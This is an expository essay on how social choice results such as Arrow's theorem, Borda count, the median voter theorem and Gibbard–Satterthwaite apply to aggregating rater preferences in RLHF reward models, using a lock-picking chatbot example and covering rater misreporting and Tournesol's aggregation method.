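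His example has a prude, a lewd person and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which the prude, the lewd person or nobody will read. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let the lewd person enjoy it. The lewd person would most like the prude to have to read it, but would rather read it than have it go unread. What each person reads is their own business. The prude would rather nobody read the book than read it, which rules out the prude reading it. The lewd person would rather read it than have nobody read it, which rules out nobody reading it. That leaves the lewd person reading it, but both would rather the prude read it, so unanimity rules that out too.

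Mishra adapts the story to RLHF with three statements about a political party: (1) it is fascist, (2) it is not fascist, and (3) it is hard to classify. One rater ranks them 3, 1, 2 and the other 2, 3, 1. The first rater has the right to decide between statements 1 and 3, and chooses 3. The second has the right to decide between statements 2 and 3, and chooses 2. But these rankings don't produce the paradox. The raters agree only that statement 3 is better than statement 1, so a system can output statement 2 without breaking any condition. For the paradox, the second rater would have to rank them 1, 2, 3, so that both raters preferred statement 1 to statement 2. Sen's theorem still holds, but the example doesn't show that it applies.

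Sen's theorem is also difficult to apply to a single reward model. If a model gives all users the same response, changing that response changes it for everybody, so no pair of options differs only in one person's private affairs. The rights in Sen's theorem make sense when an option specifies which user gets which response. Sen's conflict is therefore a problem for personalised systems, and Mishra recommends something similar, a family of models each aligned with a particular group or task. Even then, the conflict arises only if people care about what others read. They plausibly do in the case of the lock-picking question, where some raters may object to anyone getting instructions without warnings.

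### Which conditions does a reward model need?

Dai and Fleisig call it naive to read Arrow's theorem as proof that democracy based on direct public input is untenable. They argue that the properties a voting procedure should have depend on the decision. They cite the political theorist David Miller, who argued in 1992 that Borda count often works well but that key normative decisions might demand majority rule. For example, a developer could accept a compromise on answer length but still want a majority to decide whether the chatbot explains lock-picking.

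Dropping Arrow's requirement of a full ranking doesn't help much on its own, even though users only see the responses that the policy produces. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a similar theorem holds for rules that return only a winner, or a set of acceptable options. Standard policy training also needs scores for mediocre responses, because the policy produces many of them before it improves. Some newer methods avoid scores by training the policy directly on pairwise preferences. Halpern and colleagues discuss one of them, Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two policies.

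The unrestricted domain condition is also stronger than developers need. Each prompt has its own profile of rater preferences, and the same loss has to handle tens of thousands of profiles, but not every possible one. Raters largely agree about many prompts, such as simple questions of fact. But a restriction helps only if it excludes the profiles that lead to Arrow's impossibility result, and it also has to hold for contested prompts, where the choice of rule matters.

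The remaining condition is IIA, and according to Conitzer and colleagues, the general lesson of research since Arrow is that it must be weakened to avoid dictators, oligarchies and raters with a veto. Bradley–Terry training already weakens it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states that every way of fitting a reward model to several people's comparisons gives up one of the classical requirements, and that developers usually leave that choice implicit. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) try to make it explicit by designing loss functions that imitate different voting rules, so that developers can choose which properties to keep.

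On this reading, Arrow's theorem shows that no reward model can have every property on the list, but it rules out a fair one only if fairness requires IIA.

### Maskin's defence of Borda

IIA is attractive because it stops a third candidate from deciding the contest between two others. Under a rule that counts only first places, a new candidate similar to X can take first places from X and make Y win. The economist Eric Maskin agrees that a good rule must prevent such vote-splitting, but argues that IIA is stronger than it needs to be for this and stops a rule from responding to how strongly voters feel.

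Maskin (2020) therefore proposes a weaker version of IIA in *A modified version of Arrow's IIA condition*. The collective order of X and Y may depend only on how each voter orders them and how many candidates the voter places between them. Moving a new candidate from the bottom of some ballots to the top still can't affect this order if the candidate is never ranked between X and Y.

The modified condition permits the reversal in the lock-picking example because the 40% originally place the refusal between B and A but place nothing between them in the altered profile.

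Maskin's *A Resolution of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* replaces IIA with this condition and keeps Arrow's other conditions. It adds a further mild condition and Kenneth May's 1952 axioms for majority rule, which require a rule to treat all voters alike, treat all candidates alike and respond when a voter moves a candidate up. Borda count is the only rule that meets all of these requirements, so the impossibility no longer holds.

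Rules that award points for each place show part of the reason. Suppose first place earns 2 points, second place s points and third place none. A voter who ranks X, Y, Z gives X a lead of 2 − s over Y, and a voter who ranks Z, X, Y gives X a lead of s. Neither voter places anything between X and Y, so the modified condition requires the leads to be equal. That makes s = 1, which is Borda's scale. The full theorem also has to exclude rules that don't use points. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) studies other rules that satisfy the modified condition, so the uniqueness of Borda count also depends on Maskin's additional axioms.

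Maskin's justification for the standard loss is better than the statistical one its designers gave. But it assumes a fixed list of candidates. A language model could generate five paraphrases of the refusal, which would turn each minority rater's two points for B over A into six.

### When majorities form a cycle

Weakening IIA changes which collective rankings are acceptable, but no ranking can match every majority preference when those preferences form a cycle. Suppose three equally large groups rank the responses A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Two-thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. As in the simulated cycle of colours, the Borda counts are equal, so Bradley–Terry training gives all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair.

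Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that cycles are the only obstacle of this kind. They say that a reward model captures a set of preferences if the response that a majority prefers always gets the higher reward. This is a modest requirement, because only the order of the rewards matters and the Bradley–Terry formula need not hold. If no pair of responses is tied, such a reward model exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. A cycle rules one out because each response in the cycle would need a higher reward than the next, so the first would need a higher reward than itself. Without ties or cycles, the majority preferences put the responses in a single order, and any rewards that decrease along that order capture them.

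The theorem is about whether suitable rewards exist, but standard training may not find them even when they do. The lock-picking profile has no cycle, and rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C would match all three pairwise majorities. However, the Bradley–Terry fit puts B first.

Liu and colleagues also find that with three responses, about 6% of the possible ways of dividing the raters among the six rankings produce a cycle. As the number of responses grows, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast if there are at least three raters.

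Under their simplest assumption, each rater independently draws a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. With three raters, any three responses then form a cycle with probability 1/18, so a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate triples, and the chance that none of the ten is a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰, or about 56%. For 300 responses, the same calculation gives less than 1%. These figures are upper limits on the chance of avoiding a cycle, since they ignore overlapping triples.

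The second assumption, called the Luce model, allows some responses to be more popular than others. Each response has a positive weight. A rater draws a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the rest, and so on. The weights must stay between two fixed positive limits however many responses there are, so no response can become overwhelmingly better or worse than the others. Cycles become near certain under this assumption too.

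In the theorems of Liu and colleagues, cycles become near certain as the number of responses grows, and the convergence is exponential. Later papers describe the result differently. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, say that cycles become near certain as the pool of raters grows. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, correctly refer to the number of responses but call the convergence polynomial. The distinction between raters and responses matters in practice because adding raters can make cycles disappear. With a fixed list of responses and unequal weights in the Luce model, the majorities settle into the order of the weights as the sample grows.

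How well the theorems describe real raters depends on whether their disagreements resemble independent random draws. Under both assumptions, all raters draw from the same distribution and differ only by chance. Groups with settled views can disagree in a different way. If 60% of raters share one ranking and the other 40% share another, the larger group's preference wins every pairwise contest, so no cycle appears however many responses there are.

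A cycle may also do little harm. Among hundreds of responses, a cycle of three mediocre ones is enough to prevent any reward model from matching every majority preference, but it needn't affect which response comes first. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them all. However, they also show that, under the same assumptions, the probability that any Condorcet winner exists falls towards zero as the number of responses grows. With three raters, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n responses.

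### Majorities of one

Xiao and colleagues try to explain why standard training works well in practice, even though it can override majorities, by looking at how developers collect comparisons. If only one rater judges each pair, as was usual for InstructGPT, the recorded win rate on a pair is either 0 or 1, and a response's Borda count is the number of comparisons it has won.

Under this assumption, Xiao and colleagues prove that reward learning finds the Condorcet winner if the recorded comparisons contain one, and returns the majority ranking if there is one. It finds the Condorcet winner because, among n responses, that winner has n − 1 wins and every other response has at most n − 2.

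But a majority in this theorem is a majority of one. The theorem shows that training respects the recorded choices, which may differ from what most raters want. Suppose a different randomly chosen rater judges each pair in the lock-picking example. B always beats C, and A has a 60% chance of winning each of its two contests:

| Recorded results for A | Probability | Order of the rewards |
|---|---|---|
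| Beats B and C | 36% | A, B, C |
| Beats B, loses to C | 24% | All equal |
| Loses to B, beats C | 24% | B, A, C |
| Loses to B and C | 16% | B, C, A |

A is the Condorcet winner among the raters, but it gets the highest reward in only 36% of such datasets, while B gets it in 40%. In the remaining 24%, the data contain a cycle that doesn't exist in the population, and B and C get equal rewards even though every rater prefers B. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that unanimity can fail under their assumption, and explain this by allowing an individual rater's choices to be cyclical. The table shows that unanimity can also fail when every rater is consistent. If one rater judges all three pairs, as the InstructGPT raters did when they ranked a set of responses, no cycle can occur, but A still comes first only 60% of the time.

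A neural network also learns from many similar prompts at once. If a thousand prompts resemble the lock-picking question and a different rater judges each pair, the combined judgments will be close to the original 60–40 split, and the Borda order should return. The theorem treats each prompt separately and doesn't cover this case.

Xiao and colleagues describe the agreement with majorities as largely an incidental result of cost-cutting. They recommend switching to the Copeland rule if developers start paying several raters per pair. A simpler explanation for the success of RLHF is that raters agree well enough on most prompts that all sensible rules give similar results, though only data can show whether this is true.

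### Can a coarser reward model avoid the problem?

So far each response has had its own reward. In practice, a neural network converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the reward from that, so two responses with the same embedding must get the same reward. Dong and colleagues ask how this constraint affects disagreements that no set of rewards can fit.

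They split a reward model's excess loss, its shortfall from perfect predictions, into two parts. The embedding loss comes from distinctions that the embedding discards. The agreement cost comes from preferences that the embedding preserves but that no single reward can express. Their example uses the three-way cycle with majorities of two-thirds. If the embedding gives responses A and C the same numbers, the model has to predict an even split between them, which is wrong. If the embedding separates all three responses, the model can represent each majority alone, but not all three together. A two-thirds majority requires a reward gap of log 2, or about 0.69, so the three gaps around the cycle would have to add up to about 2.08, but reward differences around any loop add up to zero.

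A more detailed embedding therefore reduces the embedding loss but can increase the agreement loss. Dong and colleagues proved bounds on the two losses that move in these opposite directions, and showed the same for direct preference optimisation. They tested this on simulated raters and on three real datasets: ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgments of chatbot conversations. As the embeddings became more detailed, the first loss fell and the second rose. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

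A coarse embedding does not solve the aggregation problem. In the three-way cycle, the best possible model predicts an even split on every pair whether the embedding separates all the responses, some or none. The excess loss is about 0.057 per comparison in each case, and only its division into the two parts changes. More generally, a model with a more detailed embedding can always give the same rewards as one with a coarser embedding, so the extra detail can't raise the lowest achievable loss on the same data unless something else restricts the rewards. Dong and colleagues restrict them in their theorem, and imperfect fitting could have a similar effect in the experiments. Either could explain why the total was lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

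Their paper does show that measured conflict among raters depends on the reward model. If the model can't distinguish between two responses, it will show no conflict over them, even if the raters disagree strongly.

### Ways out

Each way around Arrow's theorem drops or changes one of its assumptions. If preferences have enough structure, the combinations of rankings that cause the problem never occur. The best-known example is single-peaked preferences, where everyone judges the responses by their position on one line, such as from blunt to cautious. Majority cycles can't arise under these preferences.

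Another way is to collect more than rankings. If raters could report the strength of their preferences on a common scale, the reward model could average their utilities, and the average for A would not depend on whether C was available. Ordinary comparisons don't supply such a scale, but developers who have nothing else can weaken IIA, as every Borda-based reward model already does, and debate which other responses should be allowed to affect the ranking of a pair.

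The policy doesn't have to follow a ranking either. In the three-way cycle, it could give each response a third of the time, which treats the three groups equally. But whichever response a user gets, two-thirds of the raters would have preferred a particular alternative.

Finally, a developer can train several reward models. With separate models for the two groups in the lock-picking example, the 60% would get the full answer and the 40% would get the answer with warnings, so everyone would get their first choice. This works if raters care only about the answers they receive. If the 40% want warnings because they worry about burglars, a separate model doesn't address that worry, because the other 60% would still get the full answer.

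## Does a reward model follow the median rater?

The three lock-picking responses can be ordered from least to most cautious: the full answer A, the answer with warnings B and the refusal C. The 60% group prefers less cautious responses, and the 40% group likes B best. Both groups' preferences are single-peaked, which means that each rater has one favorite point in this order and prefers the nearer of any two responses on the same side of it.

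In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved the median voter theorem, which applies under this condition. If an odd number of raters are ordered by their favourite responses, the middle rater's favourite beats every other response in a head-to-head majority vote. In the lock-picking example the middle rater belongs to the 60%, so the median rater's favourite is A. Bradley–Terry training gives B the highest reward, so it can depart from the median rater even when the raters' preferences meet Black's condition.

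### Why the middle rater's favourite wins

Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, prove the theorem in a few lines. The proof compares the median rater's favourite response, M, with a less cautious one. The median rater prefers M, and so does everyone whose favourite is at least as cautious as M, because M lies between the less cautious response and their favourite. These raters form a majority. The same argument in reverse covers more cautious responses. If the number of raters is even, there are two middle raters, and every response from one's favourite to the other's at least ties with all the rest.

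The theorem also ranks the remaining responses. Removing M leaves preferences over the others single-peaked, so they have a new median favourite, which takes second place. *Bloc Voting on Single Peaked Preferences* (2026) builds the full majority ranking by repeating this step. For the lock-picking question, that ranking is A, B, C. Because the majorities never form a cycle, the theorem of Liu and colleagues implies that there are rewards that match all of them.

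However, the majority ranking may not match any rater's own ranking. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, three raters rank four responses a, b, c, d; b, c, d, a; and c, b, a, d. The majority ranking is b, c, a, d. Following the median rater therefore means adopting only that person's first choice. A reward model has to score every response, so it needs a different median rater further down the ranking.

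People often confuse Black's theorem with Anthony Downs's claim in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that two parties competing for votes will both move towards the median voter. Black identified the position that would win a majority vote. Downs argued that parties would propose it because a party that strays from the middle loses the election. Reward model training has no such pressure. It adjusts rewards to predict the recorded choices, and no rival reward model takes over if a majority dislikes the result. AI companies compete for users, but a company can succeed by serving a minority, so this competition needn't move companies to the median either.

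### Why the fitted rewards land elsewhere

The median depends only on the raters' favourites, whereas under ideal conditions the fitted rewards follow Borda count, which depends on how many of the sampled responses each response beats. Borda count therefore also depends on where the sampled responses lie.

Suppose caution is measured on a scale from 0 for a complete answer to 10 for a flat refusal. If 60% of raters want 0 and 40% want 6, the median is 0. Suppose also that every rater prefers whichever response is nearer to their ideal, and that the sampled responses are spread evenly over the whole scale. A response at 0 then wins every comparison among the 60% and none among the 40%, for an average win rate of 60%. A response at 6 wins every comparison among the 40% and, among the 60%, beats the two-fifths of responses that are more cautious. Its average win rate is 64%, so the minority's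 ideal gets the highest reward.

The majority loses because its ideal lies at the end of the scale. When a response moves from 3 to 4, the 60% now prefer the responses between 3 and 4 to it, and these are a tenth of the total. The 40%, whose ideal is 6, now prefer it to those same responses and to the ones between 8 and 9, which are equally far from 6 on the other side. Together these are two tenths of the total. The move therefore lowers the average win rate by 6 percentage points among the majority's comparisons and raises it by 8 among the minority's.

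If the language model never produces anything more cautious than 6, the two groups' ideals lie at opposite ends of the range, and a response at 0 wins by 60% to 40%. The raters' preferences haven't changed and the median is still 0, but the response the reward model scores highest has moved from one group's ideal to the other's.

Developers influence this range when they choose which responses to send to raters. According to Stanford's textbook chapter, a pipeline may oversample longer or more controversial outputs, which changes the implicit voting rule.

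Borda count also depends on how raters rank the options below their first choice. When the lock-picking minority switched from B, C, A to B, A, C, the reward model's highest-scoring option changed from B to A. Both rankings are single-peaked with the same peak, so the median stayed at A.

### When the two agree

With only two responses, Borda count is majority voting, and the median rater sides with the majority. Borda count also agrees with the median rater if the sampled responses are evenly spaced along the line and extend far beyond every rater's ideal in both directions. The number of responses a rater prefers to a given response is then proportional to that response's distance from the rater's ideal. Borda count therefore favours the response with the smallest average distance from the raters' ideals, and the median minimises that average. In the caution example, this would require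 responses that are somehow less cautious than a complete answer.

Near-unanimity also works, but the majority required can be very large. For n responses, Borda count is certain to pick a response only if more than (n − 1)/n of the raters rank it first. That is two-thirds for three responses and eight-ninths for nine, the longest list that InstructGPT's raters ranked. Suppose 88% of raters rank nine responses from plainest to most cautious, while the other 12% put the second-plainest first and the plainest last. The plainest response wins 88% of its comparisons and the second-plainest wins 89%, so Borda count puts the favourite of 88% of the raters second.

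A developer could find the median rater's favourite from ordinary comparisons if the order of the responses along the line is known. A rater prefers the more cautious of two neighbouring responses exactly when their favourite is that response or an even more cautious one. In the lock-picking data, 40% prefer B to A and nobody prefers C to B, so 60% of the favourites are A, 40% are B and none are C, which makes A the median. This method needs choices from many raters, not just one, on each neighbouring pair.

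### Medians, means and exaggeration

Suppose five raters want answers of 100, 200, 300, 900 and 1,000 words. The median is 300 and the mean is 500. If the rater who wants 1,000 claims to want 3,000, the mean rises to 900, close to what that rater wants, while the median stays at 300. The rater who wants 100 can't gain by lying under the median rule either, because reporting a lower number changes nothing and reporting a number above 300 pushes the result further away.

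In 1980, Hervé Moulin described all the rules with this kind of protection. His theorem, as Elkind and colleagues state it, assumes single-peaked preferences on a fixed line. It covers rules that treat all n raters alike, never choose a response when every rater prefers another, and are strategyproof, meaning that no rater can gain by misreporting. Every such rule takes the median of the n reported favourites and n − 1 fixed values, often called phantom voters. Conversely, any choice of fixed values produces such a rule.

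With five raters, the rule uses four phantoms. Placing two at each end of the scale gives the ordinary median, 3, because they cancel out. Placing all four at the bottom gives the lowest favourite, 1. On a scale from 0 to 10, placing them at 2, 4, 6 and 8 gives 4, and Elkind and colleagues note that such evenly spaced phantoms approximate the mean. A developer can therefore move the result part of the way towards an average without rewarding exaggeration. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, without a restriction such as single-peakedness, only dictatorial rules are strategyproof when at least three outcomes can win.

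Raters may not realise that they do best by reporting honestly. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (Bade and Gonczarowski, 2016) uses a stricter test, under which the worst outcome after telling the truth must be at least as good as the best outcome after a lie. Median voting fails this test because an honest rater may get the response they like least, if everyone else asks for it, while a rater who lies may get their ideal, if everyone else asks for that. Raters need to do some reasoning to see that the lie didn't help.

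The median also has a justification that doesn't depend on preventing lying. In *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, Nakada and Yoshimura (2026) look for a rule that works when only the raters' favourites are known. Their main condition is that no majority could prefer another response to the chosen one under any single-peaked rankings with those favourites. They also require that changes to the most extreme favourites have no effect on the choice. Among rules that never choose something everyone likes less than an available alternative, only the median meets both conditions. This approach suits preference data, where developers see only fragments of each ranking.

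The median resists extreme reports even when they are sincere, which can be a drawback. Measured in hundreds of words, the total distance between the five raters' ideals and the outcome is 16 at the median and 18 at the mean, so the median is better if each extra hundred words of distance is equally annoying. If large misses are disproportionately bad, the mean can be better because it lowers the sum of squared distances from 90 to 70. The median would also stay the same if the two raters who want long answers had a medical need for detail.

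### More than one dimension

Length and caution can vary separately, so a response may be a point in a plane rather than on a line. If three raters' ideal points form a triangle, and each rater prefers whatever lies nearer to their own, then every point loses a majority vote to some other point. No point lies on all three lines that form the sides of the triangle, so there is always a side whose line it misses. Moving the point perpendicularly to that line brings it closer to the ideal points at both ends of the side, so two of the three raters prefer the new point.

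Charles Plott showed in 1967 that the exceptions require exact symmetry. With an odd number of raters, a point that beats all others must be some rater's ideal, and the other ideals must form pairs on exactly opposite sides of it. A slight change in one rater's view can break this symmetry. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that without such a winner, a series of majority votes can lead from any point in the plane to any other.

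These results cover every conceivable response, but raters compare only a handful, one of which may well beat the rest. Even so, three responses can form a Condorcet cycle in two dimensions, and Elkind and colleagues draw an example. They also prove that, under one extension of single-peakedness to several dimensions, two dimensions can accommodate any rankings of up to four responses, and three dimensions any rankings of up to sixteen. The multidimensional assumption therefore doesn't exclude any rankings when the lists are this short.

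An obvious repair, taking the median separately in each dimension, can select an answer that every rater likes less than some alternative. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) gives an example in which three raters have ideals at (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). One might want a diagram, another a source and the third a safety tip. For each addition, two of the three raters want none, so the result is (0,0,0), an answer with no additions. All three would prefer a little of everything, at (1/3,1/3,1/3), which is about 0.82 from each ideal, while (0,0,0) is at a distance of 1. The rule therefore violates unanimity.

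According to *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Euclidean and Manhattan Space* (2020), when raters judge by straight-line distance, no rule in three or more dimensions can treat raters alike, respect unanimity and be strategyproof all at once. In two dimensions with an odd number of raters, the dimension-by-dimension median has all three properties. The geometric median, which minimises the total distance to the raters' ideals, would choose (1/3,1/3,1/3) in the example, but it gives weaker protection against misreporting.

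Even in two dimensions, the result depends on how one draws the axes. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) states the two-dimensional theorem for any choice of coordinate system. Suppose three raters' ideals for length and caution are (0,0), (4,0) and (0,4). Taking the median of each quality separately gives (0,0). Taking the medians of their sum and difference instead gives 4 and 0, which corresponds to (2,2). Length and caution are at least recognisable qualities, but a neural network's embedding has no privileged axes, so a median taken there would partly reflect an arbitrary choice.

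The repair also assumes that a rater's ideal on one dimension doesn't depend on the others. Stanford's chapter points out that this is often false of preferences about helpfulness and harm, because a very helpful response may necessarily carry some risk.

### Is rater disagreement one-dimensional?

Single-peaked preferences are plausible for length, since someone who wants 300 words will rarely like 1,000 better than 600. Political slant resembles the left-to-right ordering of candidates, for which political scientists often assume single-peaked preferences. The assumption is less safe for caution. Suppose a chatbot asked about lock-picking can explain it plainly (A), explain it with a lecture (B) or refuse (C). Some raters may think it should refuse but that, if it does explain, it should leave out the lecture. They rank the responses C, A, B, which puts the middle option last. If the other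 raters rank them A, B, C or B, C, A, and each of the three groups is less than half of the total, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even though everyone is judging caution alone.

Testing the assumption requires several people to rank the same responses. A dataset with one rater per prompt can't refute it, because any single ranking of n responses is single-peaked on 2^(n−1) different orderings of them. Even with a few raters, the test is weak. Rankings of three responses are all single-peaked on some shared ordering exactly when at least one response is nobody's last choice. If three raters ranked the responses at random, this would happen 78% of the time. With ten raters it would happen only about 5% of the time, so a good fit would be meaningful evidence for the assumption.

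Elections offer some indirect evidence, since several studies cited by Elkind and colleagues suggest that Condorcet cycles are rare in real elections. Single-peaked preferences would make cycles rare, but so would a large bloc of like-minded voters. Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users rate explanatory notes on posts, also assumes that preferences have a simple structure. According to Stanford's chapter, it models each rating with a few ideological factors and publishes notes that score well after accounting for them. The model doesn't test this assumption, and ratings of political notes are where one would most expect a single left–right divide.

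The responses in real comparisons also differ on several dimensions at once. A response with warnings is usually longer than one without, so a rater who picks the one without may object to the warnings or to the length. Therefore, even if raters have single-peaked preferences on each quality, there can be no single ordering of whole responses on which all their preferences are single-peaked.

### A quantile rule in use

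Tournesol, a platform run by a Swiss association, asks users which of two YouTube videos they would recommend more widely. Like a reward model, it turns many people's comparisons into one score per item, but it aggregates openly and as a separate step. *Tournesol* (2021) describes its original method, which fitted individual and global scores together by minimising one loss. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in use since September 2023.

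The system first fits a generalised Bradley–Terry model to each user's comparisons separately, so disagreement between users can't distort the fit. It then puts the users' scores on a common scale and combines them for each video. It gives more weight to users the platform has reason to trust, which limits the influence of fake accounts.

An ordinary median would be a dangerous way to combine the scores, because most videos have few raters. If just one person has scored a video, the median is that person's score, however absurd. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, therefore choose the score z that minimises

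z²/(2L) + Σ |z − θₙ|,

where θₙ is voter n's score and L is a constant. The sum alone would give the ordinary median. Each voter pulls z towards their own score with the same force, however far away it is, and the first term pulls back towards zero more strongly as z grows. One voter can therefore shift the result by at most L. With L = 0.1, the value Tournesol uses, a lone voter who gives a video a score of a million raises it to 0.1. Ten voters who all sincerely give it 5 raise it only to 1, so good videos with few raters stay underrated.

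Hoang and colleagues also deliberately moved away from the median. Their rule aims at the 20th percentile of users' scores, so that a video does well only if most users rate it well. They wanted to favour videos that are good by consensus over ones that half the community finds excellent and the other half very bad. Suppose each rater in the lock-picking example gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their third. The median scores are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. At the 20th percentile, A drops to 0 because 40% of raters put it last, while B still scores 1 and wins, as it does under Borda count. Unlike Borda count, this rule would give the same result for A and B without the refusal, provided their scores from each rater stayed the same.

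The response with the highest median score can differ from the median rater's favourite, even though both are A here. Suppose three raters score one response 3, 5 and 0, and another 2, 4 and 10. The first response has the lower median score, 3 against 4, but two of the three raters prefer it. Black's theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that Tournesol would follow majorities even if it used the 50th percentile.

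When Hoang and colleagues reported on Tournesol, more than 10,000 active users had contributed over 190,000 comparisons of some 35,000 videos, so the system works at a substantial scale. The evidence that it works well is weaker. The researchers tested its resistance to untrustworthy users on synthetic data, and several active users welcomed the change, but they collected no systematic feedback. To use Tournesol's method, a language model developer would need to keep track of who made each comparison. Scoring a chatbot's new responses would also require individual models that generalise to new items, because each user's scores cover only the videos they have compared. Hoang and colleagues list that as future work.

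## Can raters steer the model by misreporting their preferences?

In the lock-picking example, the raters who want the full answer A can get it by lying about the other two responses. When everyone is honest, the answer with warnings B has a higher average win rate than A, so standard training gives B the highest reward. Suppose some of A's supporters falsely report that the refusal C beats B:

| Share of all raters who lie | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C |
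|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| 10% | 60% | 65% | 25% |
| 25% | 60% | 57.5% | 32.5% |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | 50% |

A overtakes B once just over 20% of all raters lie, or about a third of A's supporters. The lie carries little risk for them, because C stays behind A even if they all lie. The other 40% can't retaliate, since they already rank B first and A last. Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out this kind of incentive when they showed that reward learning follows Borda count.

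Smaller groups can also gain, because the policy depends on the sizes of the rewards. If 10% of raters lie, B keeps the highest reward, but its lead over A shrinks from about 0.30 to 0.15. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that produces the three responses equally often, A's share of the policy's answers rises from 5% to 19%. With β = 1, the same lie raises A's share by only 2 percentage points and C's by 3, both taken from B's share. The lie then benefits only raters who think B is not much better than a refusal. A rater who values A at 1 and C at 0, for example, benefits only if they value B below about 0.37.

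### Why most voting rules reward some lie

Replacing Borda count with another voting rule would not remove the problem. Suppose a rule takes a ranking from each rater and chooses one response, raters may have any ranking, and at least three responses can win. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, which always chooses one particular rater's favourite.

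Strategyproofness is so restrictive because it limits which changes in a report may change the result. Suppose a rule chooses X when a rater submits one ranking and Y when the same rater submits another, while everyone else's reports stay the same. The first ranking must place X above Y, or a rater who held it would gain by submitting the second. By the same reasoning, the second must place Y above X. A rater can therefore change the winner from X to Y only by reversing the order of those two responses. This requirement resembles independence of irrelevant alternatives, and a proof can continue much as Arrow's does to show that one rater must be a dictator. Borda count violates the requirement in the lock-picking example, where the liars change the winner from B to A but rank A above B in both their honest and false reports.

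The theorem guarantees only that some rater can gain by misreporting in at least one preference profile. It doesn't establish how often such profiles occur or whether raters could recognise them. It also doesn't apply to votes between two responses, where majority rule is strategyproof.

Bade and Gonczarowski describe three well-known settings in which people's preferences are restricted enough that the theorem does not apply: single-peaked preferences, where no one gains by misreporting if the median is chosen; settings that allow payments; and the assignment of houses to people who each care only about their own house. Personalised chatbots would be an even easier case than houses, because two users can receive the same answer. Users who cared only about their own answers would have no reason to lie about what they wanted.

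### Lotteries over responses

In 1977 Gibbard extended his theorem to rules that choose by lottery, which is relevant here because a policy is a lottery over responses. A randomised rule is strategyproof if no rater can raise their expected utility by misreporting, whatever utilities underlie their ranking. Every such rule is a mixture of rules that depend on a single rater and rules that can choose only between two fixed responses. If the rule must also choose any response that all raters rank first, the only option left is random dictatorship, which draws a rater with fixed probabilities and selects that rater's favourite response.

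Random dictatorship draws one rater at random and gives the answer that rater reported as their favourite. If all raters are equally likely to be drawn, it would answer the lock-picking question in full 60% of the time and with warnings 40% of the time. No rater can gain by lying, because their report matters only if they are drawn, and reporting their true favourite then gets them that answer. But the method ignores compromises. If raters value their first choice at 2, their second at 1 and their third at 0, the lottery gives them 1.28 on average, while always answering with warnings gives them 1.4.

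Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, studied a setting where more voting rules are strategyproof. In their model, a deployed system repeatedly chooses between two options, and each person's utility is a weighted sum of the options' features. Each choice can then be put to a separate vote. People always do best by voting for the option they prefer, because a vote on one choice doesn't affect the others. Random dictatorship is one of these strategyproof rules, and Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single trained model can reproduce its expected effects to any desired accuracy, so developers needn't keep a separate model for each rater.

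They also prove that random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable welfare when a few people feel very strongly about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way. To see how much it loses in practice, they estimated people's preferences from their recorded choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. The chatbot data came from 2,387 raters. Random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the achievable welfare in all four datasets.

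Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that ordinary pooled RLHF is strategyproof in their model if raters always choose the option they prefer. This is compatible with the lock-picking example because the deployed model does something different in each case. In their setting, it chooses between the two options in each pair with the probabilities implied by the fitted rewards. Those probabilities reproduce each response's total wins, so falsely reporting that C beats B only transfers wins from B to C, which leaves A's supporters worse off. A chatbot generates its own response and, after training with a small β, nearly always produces the one with the highest reward. A therefore benefits when B's reward falls below its own, even though A has won no extra comparisons.

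Raters can gain influence by misreporting their preferences if their honest choices are partly random. For example, a rater who would honestly choose one response 60% of the time has more influence by choosing it every time.

### One dishonest rater among many

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses methods that keep each rater's comparisons separate, as many proposals for handling disagreement do. In the paper's model, each of k raters judges n pairs of responses chosen in advance. Rater i's reward for a response is a sum of its d known features, weighted by the vector θᵢ. Raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and a dishonest rater answers as someone with different weights would. Each rater wants a high reward from the final policy, whereas the developer wants to maximise the average reward across all raters.

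Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater can exaggerate a preference by choosing more consistently than they honestly would, without stating how strongly they feel.

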